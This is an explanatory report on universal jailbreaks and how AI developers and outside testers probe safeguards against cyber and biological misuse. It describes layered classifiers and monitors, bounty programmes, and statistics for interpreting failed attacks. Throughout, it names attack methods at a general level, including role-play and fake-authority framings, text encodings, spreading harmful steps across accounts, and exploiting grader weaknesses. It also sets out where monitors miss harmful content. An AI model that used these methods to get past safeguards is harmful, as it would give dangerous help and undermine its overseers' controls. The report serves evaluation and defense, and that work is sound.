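# Universal jailbreaks and the testing of AI safeguards against cyber and biological misuse

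## What is a universal jailbreak, and why does it matter?

A jailbreak is a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards, which are all the measures a developer takes to stop the model from helping with prohibited tasks such as writing ransomware or modifying a toxin. Most jailbreaks are narrow. For example, an odd phrasing might draw out one answer the model should have withheld but fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, so anyone who has one can keep getting prohibited help. Companies that build the most capable models now report with each release whether testers found a universal jailbreak beforehand.

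The term "universal jailbreak" has no single agreed definition. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used one of the stricter definitions, which covers any prompt, script or harness (a program built around a model to feed it requests) that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were not present. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, stresses that the method has to work across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the attacks his team at the UK's AI Security Institute runs against leading models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information.

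A method that gets answers to most of a list of prohibited questions, but not all, would count as universal under OpenAI's definition but arguably not under Anthropic's. Testers deal with this by setting numerical pass marks, which differ between testers. Under any of the definitions, "universal" is narrower than it sounds. A universal cyber jailbreak may not work on questions about biological viruses or on another company's model.

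### What stands between a request and an answer

Suppose someone asks a commercial model to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first check is who is asking, because developers let some customers do more than others. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

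OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for cybersecurity. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes Blue as the ordinary model without the system-level cyber guardrails, though the model itself still refuses some requests. A separate biology programme admits organisations after checks on the institution and the intended use. OpenAI says that both programmes keep monitoring on and still block the most dangerous categories of help.

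Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest how much the tiers matter. Under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For cyber red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Ordinary safeguards withhold an ability the model already has, so the gap is a rough measure of what an attacker could gain from a universal jailbreak.

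Vetting has its own weakness, because a thief who takes over a vetted account also gains its privileges. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it also planned to offer reduced cyber refusals only to a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the model's system card.

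An ordinary user's request next goes to a classifier, a separate automated system that checks the text for signs of danger. OpenAI's first classifier is fast and determines only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower, more thorough monitor. Anthropic's classifiers can block a request immediately. On Fable 5, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice.

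Deciding what to block is hard because much of the subject matter is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Ransomware is prohibited use, and debugging is benign. Exploit development is high-risk dual use. Professional penetration testers do it every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways of giving access only to people it can trust. Searching for flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, but the classifiers deliberately block a large fraction of it as a safety margin.

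The launch settings were blunter for biology, sending most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Anthropic loosened them in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own testing, and that people trying to interpret lab results are among those who should notice the difference.

If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse it. Developers train the model to refuse by showing it many examples of dangerous requests and rewarding safe responses. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers don't miss the same requests. If each layer missed one dangerous request in ten (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, one in a hundred would get past both. If the same trick worked on both, one in ten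 would still get through. Astra also has a stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that other users can get.

Further checks run while the model is writing. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced activation classifiers, which scan the model's internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When such a pattern appears, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, and a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the danger, the answer stops there; otherwise the text resumes. The slower monitor mentioned above also runs at this stage. It is a language model trained to identify which category in a list of threats, if any, a response belongs to, and it blocks the high-risk ones.

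On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the whole monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological material it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cyber material. Many of those cases were borderline by design, so the system presumably catches a higher share of blatant requests. Still, it missed about one in five of the cyber cases, which is a lot to leave to the other layers of safeguards.

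A user can misuse a model without a jailbreak by splitting a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spreading them over sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI includes this possibility in its planning for Astra. Because such misuse can't be seen in any single exchange, developers also review conversations afterward and look for patterns across them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable 5 so that it can study and respond to jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic admits that this policy has real downsides with customers.

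The last layer is action against the account. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold gets deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Many people reach these models through another company's app, so OpenAI lets the app's developer attach an identifier to each end user. This makes it possible to act against one person without cutting off the app's other users. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool in a field where defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things.

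### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

With this many layers, getting past one of them may achieve very little. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only probably harmless requests that the classifiers were deliberately set to block. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. It might produce one kind of malicious code, for example, but not help the attacker break into a network or hide the traces afterwards. Anthropic rates these as typically of low to moderate severity. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

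Jailbreaks vary in how dangerous the unblocked behaviour is and in how many behaviours they unblock, and the two are easy to confuse. A technique could unblock a wide range of requests and still be minor if they were all harmless. The draft scale Anthropic proposes for cyber jailbreaks rates the two separately. One axis measures how far a jailbreak takes the attacker beyond the tools they already have, and another measures how many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Between that and full universality, breadth is a matter of degree, and reasonable testers can disagree about where a given finding belongs.

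### Why breadth matters

A person who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a bank needs many things to go right, and a single forbidden answer seldom supplies them all. OpenAI argues that meaningful help in cybersecurity is agentic, with the model using tools over dozens to hundreds of turns. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker needs much more effort. Anthropic similarly notes that when harm depends on several steps, a broad technique is more likely than a narrow one to cover all of them.

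Suppose an attacker wants answers to 20 prohibited questions. If each question needs its own narrow jailbreak, and each jailbreak takes 2 hours to devise, the attacker needs 40 hours. A second attacker who spends 6 hours finding one universal jailbreak can then use it to ask all 20 questions.

If each new attempt at a jailbreak also carries a 5% chance that the developer notices and bans the account, the first attacker gets through all 20 attempts with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and so has a 64% chance of being banned along the way. If the universal method counts as one attempt, its owner runs the 5% risk once.

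The comparison makes a universal jailbreak look slightly better than it is. Finding one usually takes many failed attempts, any of which might draw attention, and later review can catch a method that the real-time checks missed. The example also treats attempts as independent, but a developer that has noticed an account once will watch it more closely.

The gap widens quickly as the project gets longer. The first attacker's hours grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but the chance of finishing on one account halves with every 13 or 14 steps. For an agentic task of 200 turns, each needing a fresh jailbreak at the same 5% risk, the chance of reaching the end is about 1 in 28,500. A ban partway through such a task also interrupts the work. Someone collecting written answers keeps the ones already obtained and can open another account, so bans help against that person only to the extent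 that new accounts are hard to get.

Developers do not expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks it likely that some exist for any model, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one for Fable 5. Anthropic said it aimed to leave attackers with jailbreaks that are either narrow or take a great deal of effort to produce, and to monitor closely enough to shut down the ones that succeed. In the example, that means raising the 6 hours far above 40, so that the universal method no longer saves time, and raising the 5% as well.

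A serious objection to putting so much weight on breadth is that the arithmetic is based on an attacker who needs many answers, while an expert who is stuck on one step needs only one. Anthropic's draft scale partly accounts for this. It lets raters raise the score when a single output is bad enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

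OpenAI's position moved in the same direction. In July 2026, with GPT-5.6, it was comparatively less concerned about jailbreaks specific to one task. In September, with the more capable Astra, it still gave priority to reusable attacks but remained concerned about any task-specific failure that enables an important step towards severe harm. That is probably the right response to stronger models, because a narrow jailbreak can do more harm when the model can do more with a single request.

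### Why biology and cybersecurity get the strictest safeguards

Safeguards are much stronger on some subjects than on others. After the release of GPT-5, Davies said his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. He attributed the difference to targeted investment by the companies. A model whose rude or toxic answers circulate online can therefore still be hard to jailbreak on the subjects where its developer has worked hardest.

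Companies invest in safeguards for these two fields because the worst outcomes would be so severe. In cybersecurity, OpenAI plans for a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions in losses. In biology, companies fear a weapon that causes mass casualties. OpenAI and Anthropic both tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic calls the principle "if-then": if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the developer must apply stricter protections.

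OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Its two relevant levels are High and, above it, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

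GPT-5.6 stayed at High because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in testing could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, after it discovered new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI has obligations for Critical models before release as well as after it. It encrypted the saved versions of Astra, monitored its own staff's use of the model with tools, and delayed parts of its development for several weeks. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber is also Critical, and OpenAI at first offered it only to selected partners and trusted defenders, as Business Today's *An AI model that can hack* reported in November 2026. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in those fields.

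Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy existing weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic reworded it in version 3.3 of its policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. The earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher bar.

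MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company already treats several of its models as having the CB-1 abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models they believe could significantly help a would-be attacker if the biological safeguards were removed, and a universal jailbreak comes close to removing them.

### Hosted and downloadable models

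Almost everything described so far depends on the model being hosted, meaning that it runs on its developer's computers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, and the developer can inspect both. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Trained refusals are the only layer that comes with an open-weight model. Someone who runs it on private hardware can leave out the classifiers, nobody else sees the conversations, and there is no account to ban.

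Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals by training the model further. Davies reports much less progress in defending models when attackers can manipulate the weights directly, since they can then remove any guardrails. A model with no safeguards left to bypass is better for an attacker than a universal jailbreak. The damage is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. When testers report a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer can train a new classifier and deploy it for every user at once.

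Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on a hosted model can achieve. Those safeguards can only withhold capabilities that downloadable models lack, and each stronger open-weight release narrows that gap. Anthropic's draft scale measures how much an attacker gains over existing tools, including weaker models that are widely available. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it unblocks.

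## What can be concluded when testers find no universal jailbreak?

A report that testers found no universal jailbreak could mean that none exists, that nobody found one during the test, or that finding one would take an attacker more than a certain amount of effort. A single working method would disprove the first claim, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because attackers can send a model almost any text and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The second claim can be checked against the test records. Estimating the effort an attacker would need requires those records plus assumptions about how attackers search.

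Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to eliminate universal jailbreaks, so they don't claim that none exist when testers find none. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 on June 30, 2026, it wrote only that nobody had found one for the model yet, that expert researchers were still looking, and that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very costly to produce.

### What counts as finding one

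A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. The organisers typically set a list of forbidden questions and pay for one method that gets answers to all or nearly all of them. They also have to decide how good an answer must be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes tests that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, in which an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers therefore had little reason to look for anything more powerful. The paper reports that the evaluation protocol, rather than the safeguards, appeared to be the weakest part of the system, and that successful attackers targeted it. The number of jailbreaks found in a bounty thus depends on the grading as well as on the model.

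OpenAI evaluated the jailbreak methods of GPT-5.6's outside testers in two stages. A method first had to produce prohibited output on several examples, which OpenAI graded against criteria for biology or cybersecurity and calls a first-pass heuristic. OpenAI then tried the method on longer evaluations such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, because it most wants to block jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long agentic task.

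In *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They count a jailbreak as universal in a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of that domain's requests, or 54 of the 72.

Davies, of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes universal jailbreaks as those that let someone carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which lays out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low, gives a stricter definition. It defines a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model responds just as it would with unrestricted access.

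Suppose a tester has a method that works on 50 of FAR.AI's 72 cyber requests, or 69%. (The method is invented.)

| Criterion | Is the method universal? |
|---|---|
| Bounty that requires all or nearly all answers | No, because 22 requests still fail |
| OpenAI, first pass | Yes, because it works on several examples |
| OpenAI, long agentic tasks | Unknown until someone runs it on them |
| Timm and colleagues | No, because it falls 4 requests short of 54 |
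| Davies | Depends on whether the 50 cover what a real attack needs |
| Clymer and colleagues | No, because unrestricted access would give all 72 answers |

One tester could report a universal jailbreak based on this method while another reported none. Someone who had the method could still do a lot with it, perhaps using narrow jailbreaks to fill some of the 22 gaps.

When the question list is short, the result of a bounty depends partly on luck. If a bounty drew 10 similar questions at random, a method with a 69% success rate would get answers to all 10 only about 3% of the time, and to at least 9 about 14% of the time. A bounty can easily end with no winner even though several participants have methods that get answers to most of the questions.

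FAR.AI's pass mark is less exact than it looks because software does the scoring. Timm and colleagues compared their automated evaluators with human judgements on 600 attempts. In the cyber domain, the evaluators missed 11% of the responses that people judged to be successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged none. If they missed successes at the same rate here, a method with a score of 50 would have worked on about 56 requests, which is above the pass mark.

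For biology, the evaluators missed a third of the successes, 20 out of 60. At that rate, even a method that worked on every biology request would score about 48 on average, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. The real problem is probably smaller, because a strong jailbreak tends to produce full and specific answers, which software should recognise more easily than borderline ones. The estimate also rests on only 60 responses. Still, FAR.AI's zeros for biology deserve less confidence than its zeros for cyber.

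### What a complete claim includes

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked through nine public safety documents on leading models. Only one result in them came with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, many of them statistical. A reader who only wants to know what a zero refers to can manage with seven facts, all of which appear in this summary of one FAR.AI result:

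In the week of July 13, 2026, FAR.AI sent 1,500 fixed attacks to GPT-5.6 Sol as chat messages through the paid developer API. None of them succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any of five domains.

- The domain matters because safeguards differ so much by subject. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology but found them in the other four domains.
- The criterion decides what happens to a method like the invented one above.
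- The configuration of the model covers its settings, its tools and which safeguards were on. FAR.AI ran its first screen of GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level and did not test any model as an agent.
- The kind of attack can be static, meaning that the tester fixes it in advance, or adaptive, meaning that the tester revises it in light of the target's responses. FAR.AI used only static attacks, some of which included scripted follow-up messages.
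- The testers' access ranges from what any customer sees to grey-box access, which reveals some of the safeguards' inner workings. OpenAI showed its outside testers the verdicts of its classifiers in real time, along with the reasoning of its safety monitor. Failing with that much help is better evidence of strong safeguards than failing without it.
- Effort includes the number of people, hours and attempts, and for automated searches the computing time.
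- The date matters because attackers learn new methods and developers change their safeguards, sometimes within days.

Changing only some of these facts can reverse the result. The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 with extensive grey-box access and found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round up to launch, often within hours. OpenAI then worked to fix the ones the institute had reported. The institute's findings are compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero universal jailbreaks, which covers one collection of static attacks, but a headline such as "no universal jailbreak found" would omit this difference.

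### No success in 1,000 attacks

FAR.AI picked 1,000 of its attacks at random. Its toolkit has 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings, fake authority and text encodings, which combine into more than 100 million variants. If a share p of all variants work, 1,000 independent random picks will all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If 1% of variants worked, that probability would be about 0.004%, so 1,000 failures practically rule out a share that high. If 0.1% worked, it would be 37%, so 1,000 failures would not rule out that share.

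Analysts usually reject any success rate p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. For 1,000 failed attempts, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%. A shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three puts the limit at roughly 3/n after n attempts with no successes.

The 0.3% limit from FAR.AI's random sample still allows for as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol among the 100 million variants in its toolkit. The true number could also be zero. If only one variant worked, FAR.AI would have to test 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

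Many variants resemble each other, but this doesn't affect the calculation because FAR.AI chose them at random, whereas it would for a fixed list of prompts that someone wrote from a few templates. A model that resists one prompt will probably resist others from the same template. As a first approximation, Kaur recommends dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of these families of prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 1,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The list then counts as about 294 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

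Similarity among the attacks also makes it harder to generalise beyond FAR.AI's toolkit. All 1,000 random attacks use one of 23 core strategies for carrying the harmful request. For strategies that FAR.AI left out, the sample size is therefore closer to 23, and 23 failures give an upper limit of about 12%. Even that limit assumes the 23 are a random sample of all strategies, which they aren't. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their building blocks from public sources, where developers can find them too.

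Finding no universal jailbreak is also uninformative if the test could not have detected one. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control: first running the same procedure on a model known to have the weakness and measuring how often it succeeds. FAR.AI has something like this, because its 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows that its toolkit works against weaker safeguards. This is only modest evidence that the toolkit would expose a flaw in better-defended models, because their remaining flaws may be of a different kind.

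### No success in 1,000 hours

Human testing is usually reported in hours instead of number of attacks. Anthropic reported just over 1,000 hours for its outside bounty on Fable 5. The simplest interpretation of such a figure assumes a constant discovery rate, meaning that each hour of searching has the same small chance of success, regardless of who is searching or how long they have already searched.

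If finding a universal jailbreak takes T hours on average, the probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/T), which equals 5% when T is about 334. Testers who find none in 1,000 hours can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the average is more than about 334 hours, but not that it is more than 1,000. If the average were 500 hours, they would still find none about 14% of the time.

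An average of 334 hours per find would deter many individuals, but many people can attack a released model at once. If 200 attackers each spent 20 hours, their combined 4,000 hours would produce about 12 finds on average. This is one reason a bounty result from before release may not hold for long afterwards.

The constant rate is a poor assumption, partly because testers differ in skill. If only 100 of the 1,000 hours came from people with a real chance of success, the lower limit for someone of their ability is about 33 hours. FAR.AI's results show how much skill can matter. Of 1,000 random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were universal jailbreaks, but when an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations by hand, 231 of 500 were.

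Testers also learn as they work, so their later hours are presumably more productive than their first. OpenAI hired four private organisations to test GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and it values long-standing partners because they build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. But testers try their most promising ideas early, so the chance of success per hour can also fall. OpenAI also strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards during testing in response to what testers found, so the early hours were spent attacking an earlier version of the safeguards than the one that launched.

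New search methods are the hardest to account for, because records of past testing hours don't reflect them. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team jailbroke the earlier one in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, and the later one in more than 7 hours. He calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says that his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. An attacker who invents or buys such a method starts with a discovery rate that earlier testers never had. Automated search makes hours even harder to compare. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a high-end AI chip) searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and these can't be converted into hours of human testing.

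Part of the inference holds even if the success rate isn't constant. Kaur argues that when an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If the 1,000 hours consisted of 50 people working separately for 20 hours each, there were 50 trials. If all 50 failed, the upper limit on the success rate of a 20-hour campaign is about 6%, no matter how the chance of success varied within the 20 hours. But this limit applies only to attackers as able as those testers, and it doesn't apply to someone who works for 200 hours.

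Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer plot a curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests that person has got through after each hour of work, with partial credit for partly helpful answers. The curves show progress that a count of universal jailbreaks would miss. For example, two bounties might both end with no winner, even though the best tester in one had answers to 50 of 72 requests after 10 hours and nobody in the other had any. To account for bans, the developer lets testers continue after an offence that would have got them banned, but adds time to their recorded hours, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account.

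A developer can turn those curves into a claim about the resources attackers would need only if several assumptions hold. The requests must represent what attackers need, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones customers face. The testers should be more competent than the average novice attacker, at least as well resourced, and properly motivated. A bounty that pays only for half the detail could fail to motivate them enough. The model must also behave in the test as it would in use. Most of these assumptions are hard to settle, but if the developer states them, outsiders can at least see which one they doubt.

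### FAR.AI's lower bound on cost

Testers found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, and Timm and colleagues used that result to estimate how much finding one would cost. They are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak in any one domain, if one exists. They assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries its attacks in random order.

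This attacker first tries each attack on 8 requests and drops it unless it works on at least 4. The attacker tests the remaining attacks on a total of 103 requests each, stopping at the first attack that succeeds on at least 75% of them. By a standard sample-size formula, 103 is the smallest number of requests that gives an 80% chance of recognising an attack with a true success rate of 85%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one whose true rate is 75% or lower.

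The expected cost is then a product of the following quantities:

cost = price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

If a share s of attacks passes the screen, the average number of requests per attack is 8 + 95s. At a pass rate of 10%, the average is 17.5, compared with 103 if every attack passed. Screening lowered FAR.AI's cost estimate for Grok 4.5 in chemistry from $719 to $102.

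The number of attacks an attacker would expect to try is the number tested divided by the number that worked, after some weighting of the successful attacks by how reliably they would pass the screen and the confirmation. If 50 out of 1,000 worked, the attacker would expect to try 20. The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimate when the successful attacks are minor variations on a single idea, because the attacker is then looking for one weakness rather than 50.

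With no successes, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite number of attacks per success. Timm and colleagues therefore use the rule of three again and replace the zero with 3.0, the largest expected number of successes still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence. Dividing 1,000 attacks by 3.0 gives about 334, the same number as for the hours above, and there are no successful duplicates to correct for.

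At $14,200 for 334 attacks, each attack costs about $42.50, or about 41 cents a request if every attack takes the full 103 requests. The published bound seems to assume this, because it is also $14,200 for an attacker who skips the screen and runs all 103 requests every time. But against a model as resistant as Fable 5, an attacker who uses the screen would presumably abandon most attacks after 8 requests. At 41 cents a request, 334 attacks of 8 requests cost about $1,100, so the bound for the attacker FAR.AI describes should be much lower than $14,200.

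The bound also depends on other assumptions. The figures below apply FAR.AI's formula with the same 41 cents a request, changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Lower bound on average cost |
|---|---|
| None (published figure) | $14,200 |
| 99% confidence instead of 95% | $9,200 |
| 21 requests to confirm an attack | $2,900 |
| 441 requests to confirm an attack | $61,000 |
| Attacker abandons every failed attack after 8 requests | $1,100 |
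| 10,000 attacks tested, still no success | $142,000 |

Timm and colleagues varied the number of confirmation requests between 21 and 441, along with the pass mark and the screening rules. The dollar amounts changed but the order of the models did not, so the ranking is more robust than the amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at the bound, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to jailbreak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in between.

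As the last row of the table shows, a test ten times as large with the same outcome would raise the bound tenfold without any change to the model. The published bound is also identical for every model and domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, although the companies charge different prices. The bound mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it can't be used to compare how hard these models are to jailbreak.

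The bound is also on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of variants worked, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within about 35 attempts, for around $1,500 at the published price.

The formula leaves out some costs, such as the attacker's labour, the loss of banned accounts and the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's. It also leaves out cheaper ways to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, says that an attacker would likely need more than $14,000 to find a jailbreak "in this way", and that this does not certify safety. Another way is to use adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues excluded as too expensive to run across the whole test, though they noted that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Someone who needs only one jailbreak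 might well pay for such a search, or hire an expert like the ones at the UK institute who often needed only hours.

Even taken at face value, $14,200 is a sum that a lone attacker could afford. The novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who works alone and has little relevant experience, has a budget of up to $30,000.

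## How do developers test safeguards against biological misuse?

Until early 2025, Anthropic's Claude models relied mainly on their training to refuse requests for help with a weapon. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other safeguards blocked only 14% of jailbreak attempts on questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, describes the method Anthropic developed to improve on this. The company still uses a revised form of it for biology. Anthropic tested the original method by paying people to attack the safeguards and by running a large collection of prepared prompts against them.

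### From written rules to a classifier

The method begins with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

Anthropic trains the classifier on labelled examples written by language models. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise forbidden content in unfamiliar forms. Anthropic also adds many harmless requests to help keep the classifier from blocking everything that sounds scientific. If a new threat appears, the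 company can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Because one high estimate was enough to stop an answer, Anthropic trained this classifier on the highest estimate so far as well as on each estimate separately.

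Anthropic measured what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of the prompts that people had used to attack an early version. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training. This figure is low, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions so much. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, the first classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

### A private bounty and a public challenge

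The early version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants from the bounty platform HackerOne to attack it over two months. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. From usage logs and the participants' own reports, it estimated their total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summaries is the bottom of that range.

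Participants had to get answers to ten prohibited questions. For each question, software listed the key facts in an unguarded model's answers and counted how many appeared in the jailbroken model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is low pay for experts.

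None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six under the standard Anthropic used for payment, which required half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count it because the classifier had worked, though the bug would have been just as useful to an attacker.

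The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that answers only some of the questions still reveals worrying gaps. The bounty's results support this objection. Even the hardest question was answered in four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. A group that pooled the reported methods could therefore have answered all ten questions at half detail, although no single report did.

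Anthropic uses a simple model that treats a weapons project as a chain of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as Anthropic's best participant did, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and Anthropic calls it illustrative. An attacker who fails at one step can also try again or ask someone else.

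The early version's more basic problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With it, Claude blocked more than 95% of the attempts in the automated test, compared with 14% without it.

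From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to bypass the safeguards on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the safeguard method, reports the results in an update. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak a borderline case because it required feeding in parts of an answer and some reworking between questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

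The automated grader mistakenly declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, but Anthropic found that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes.

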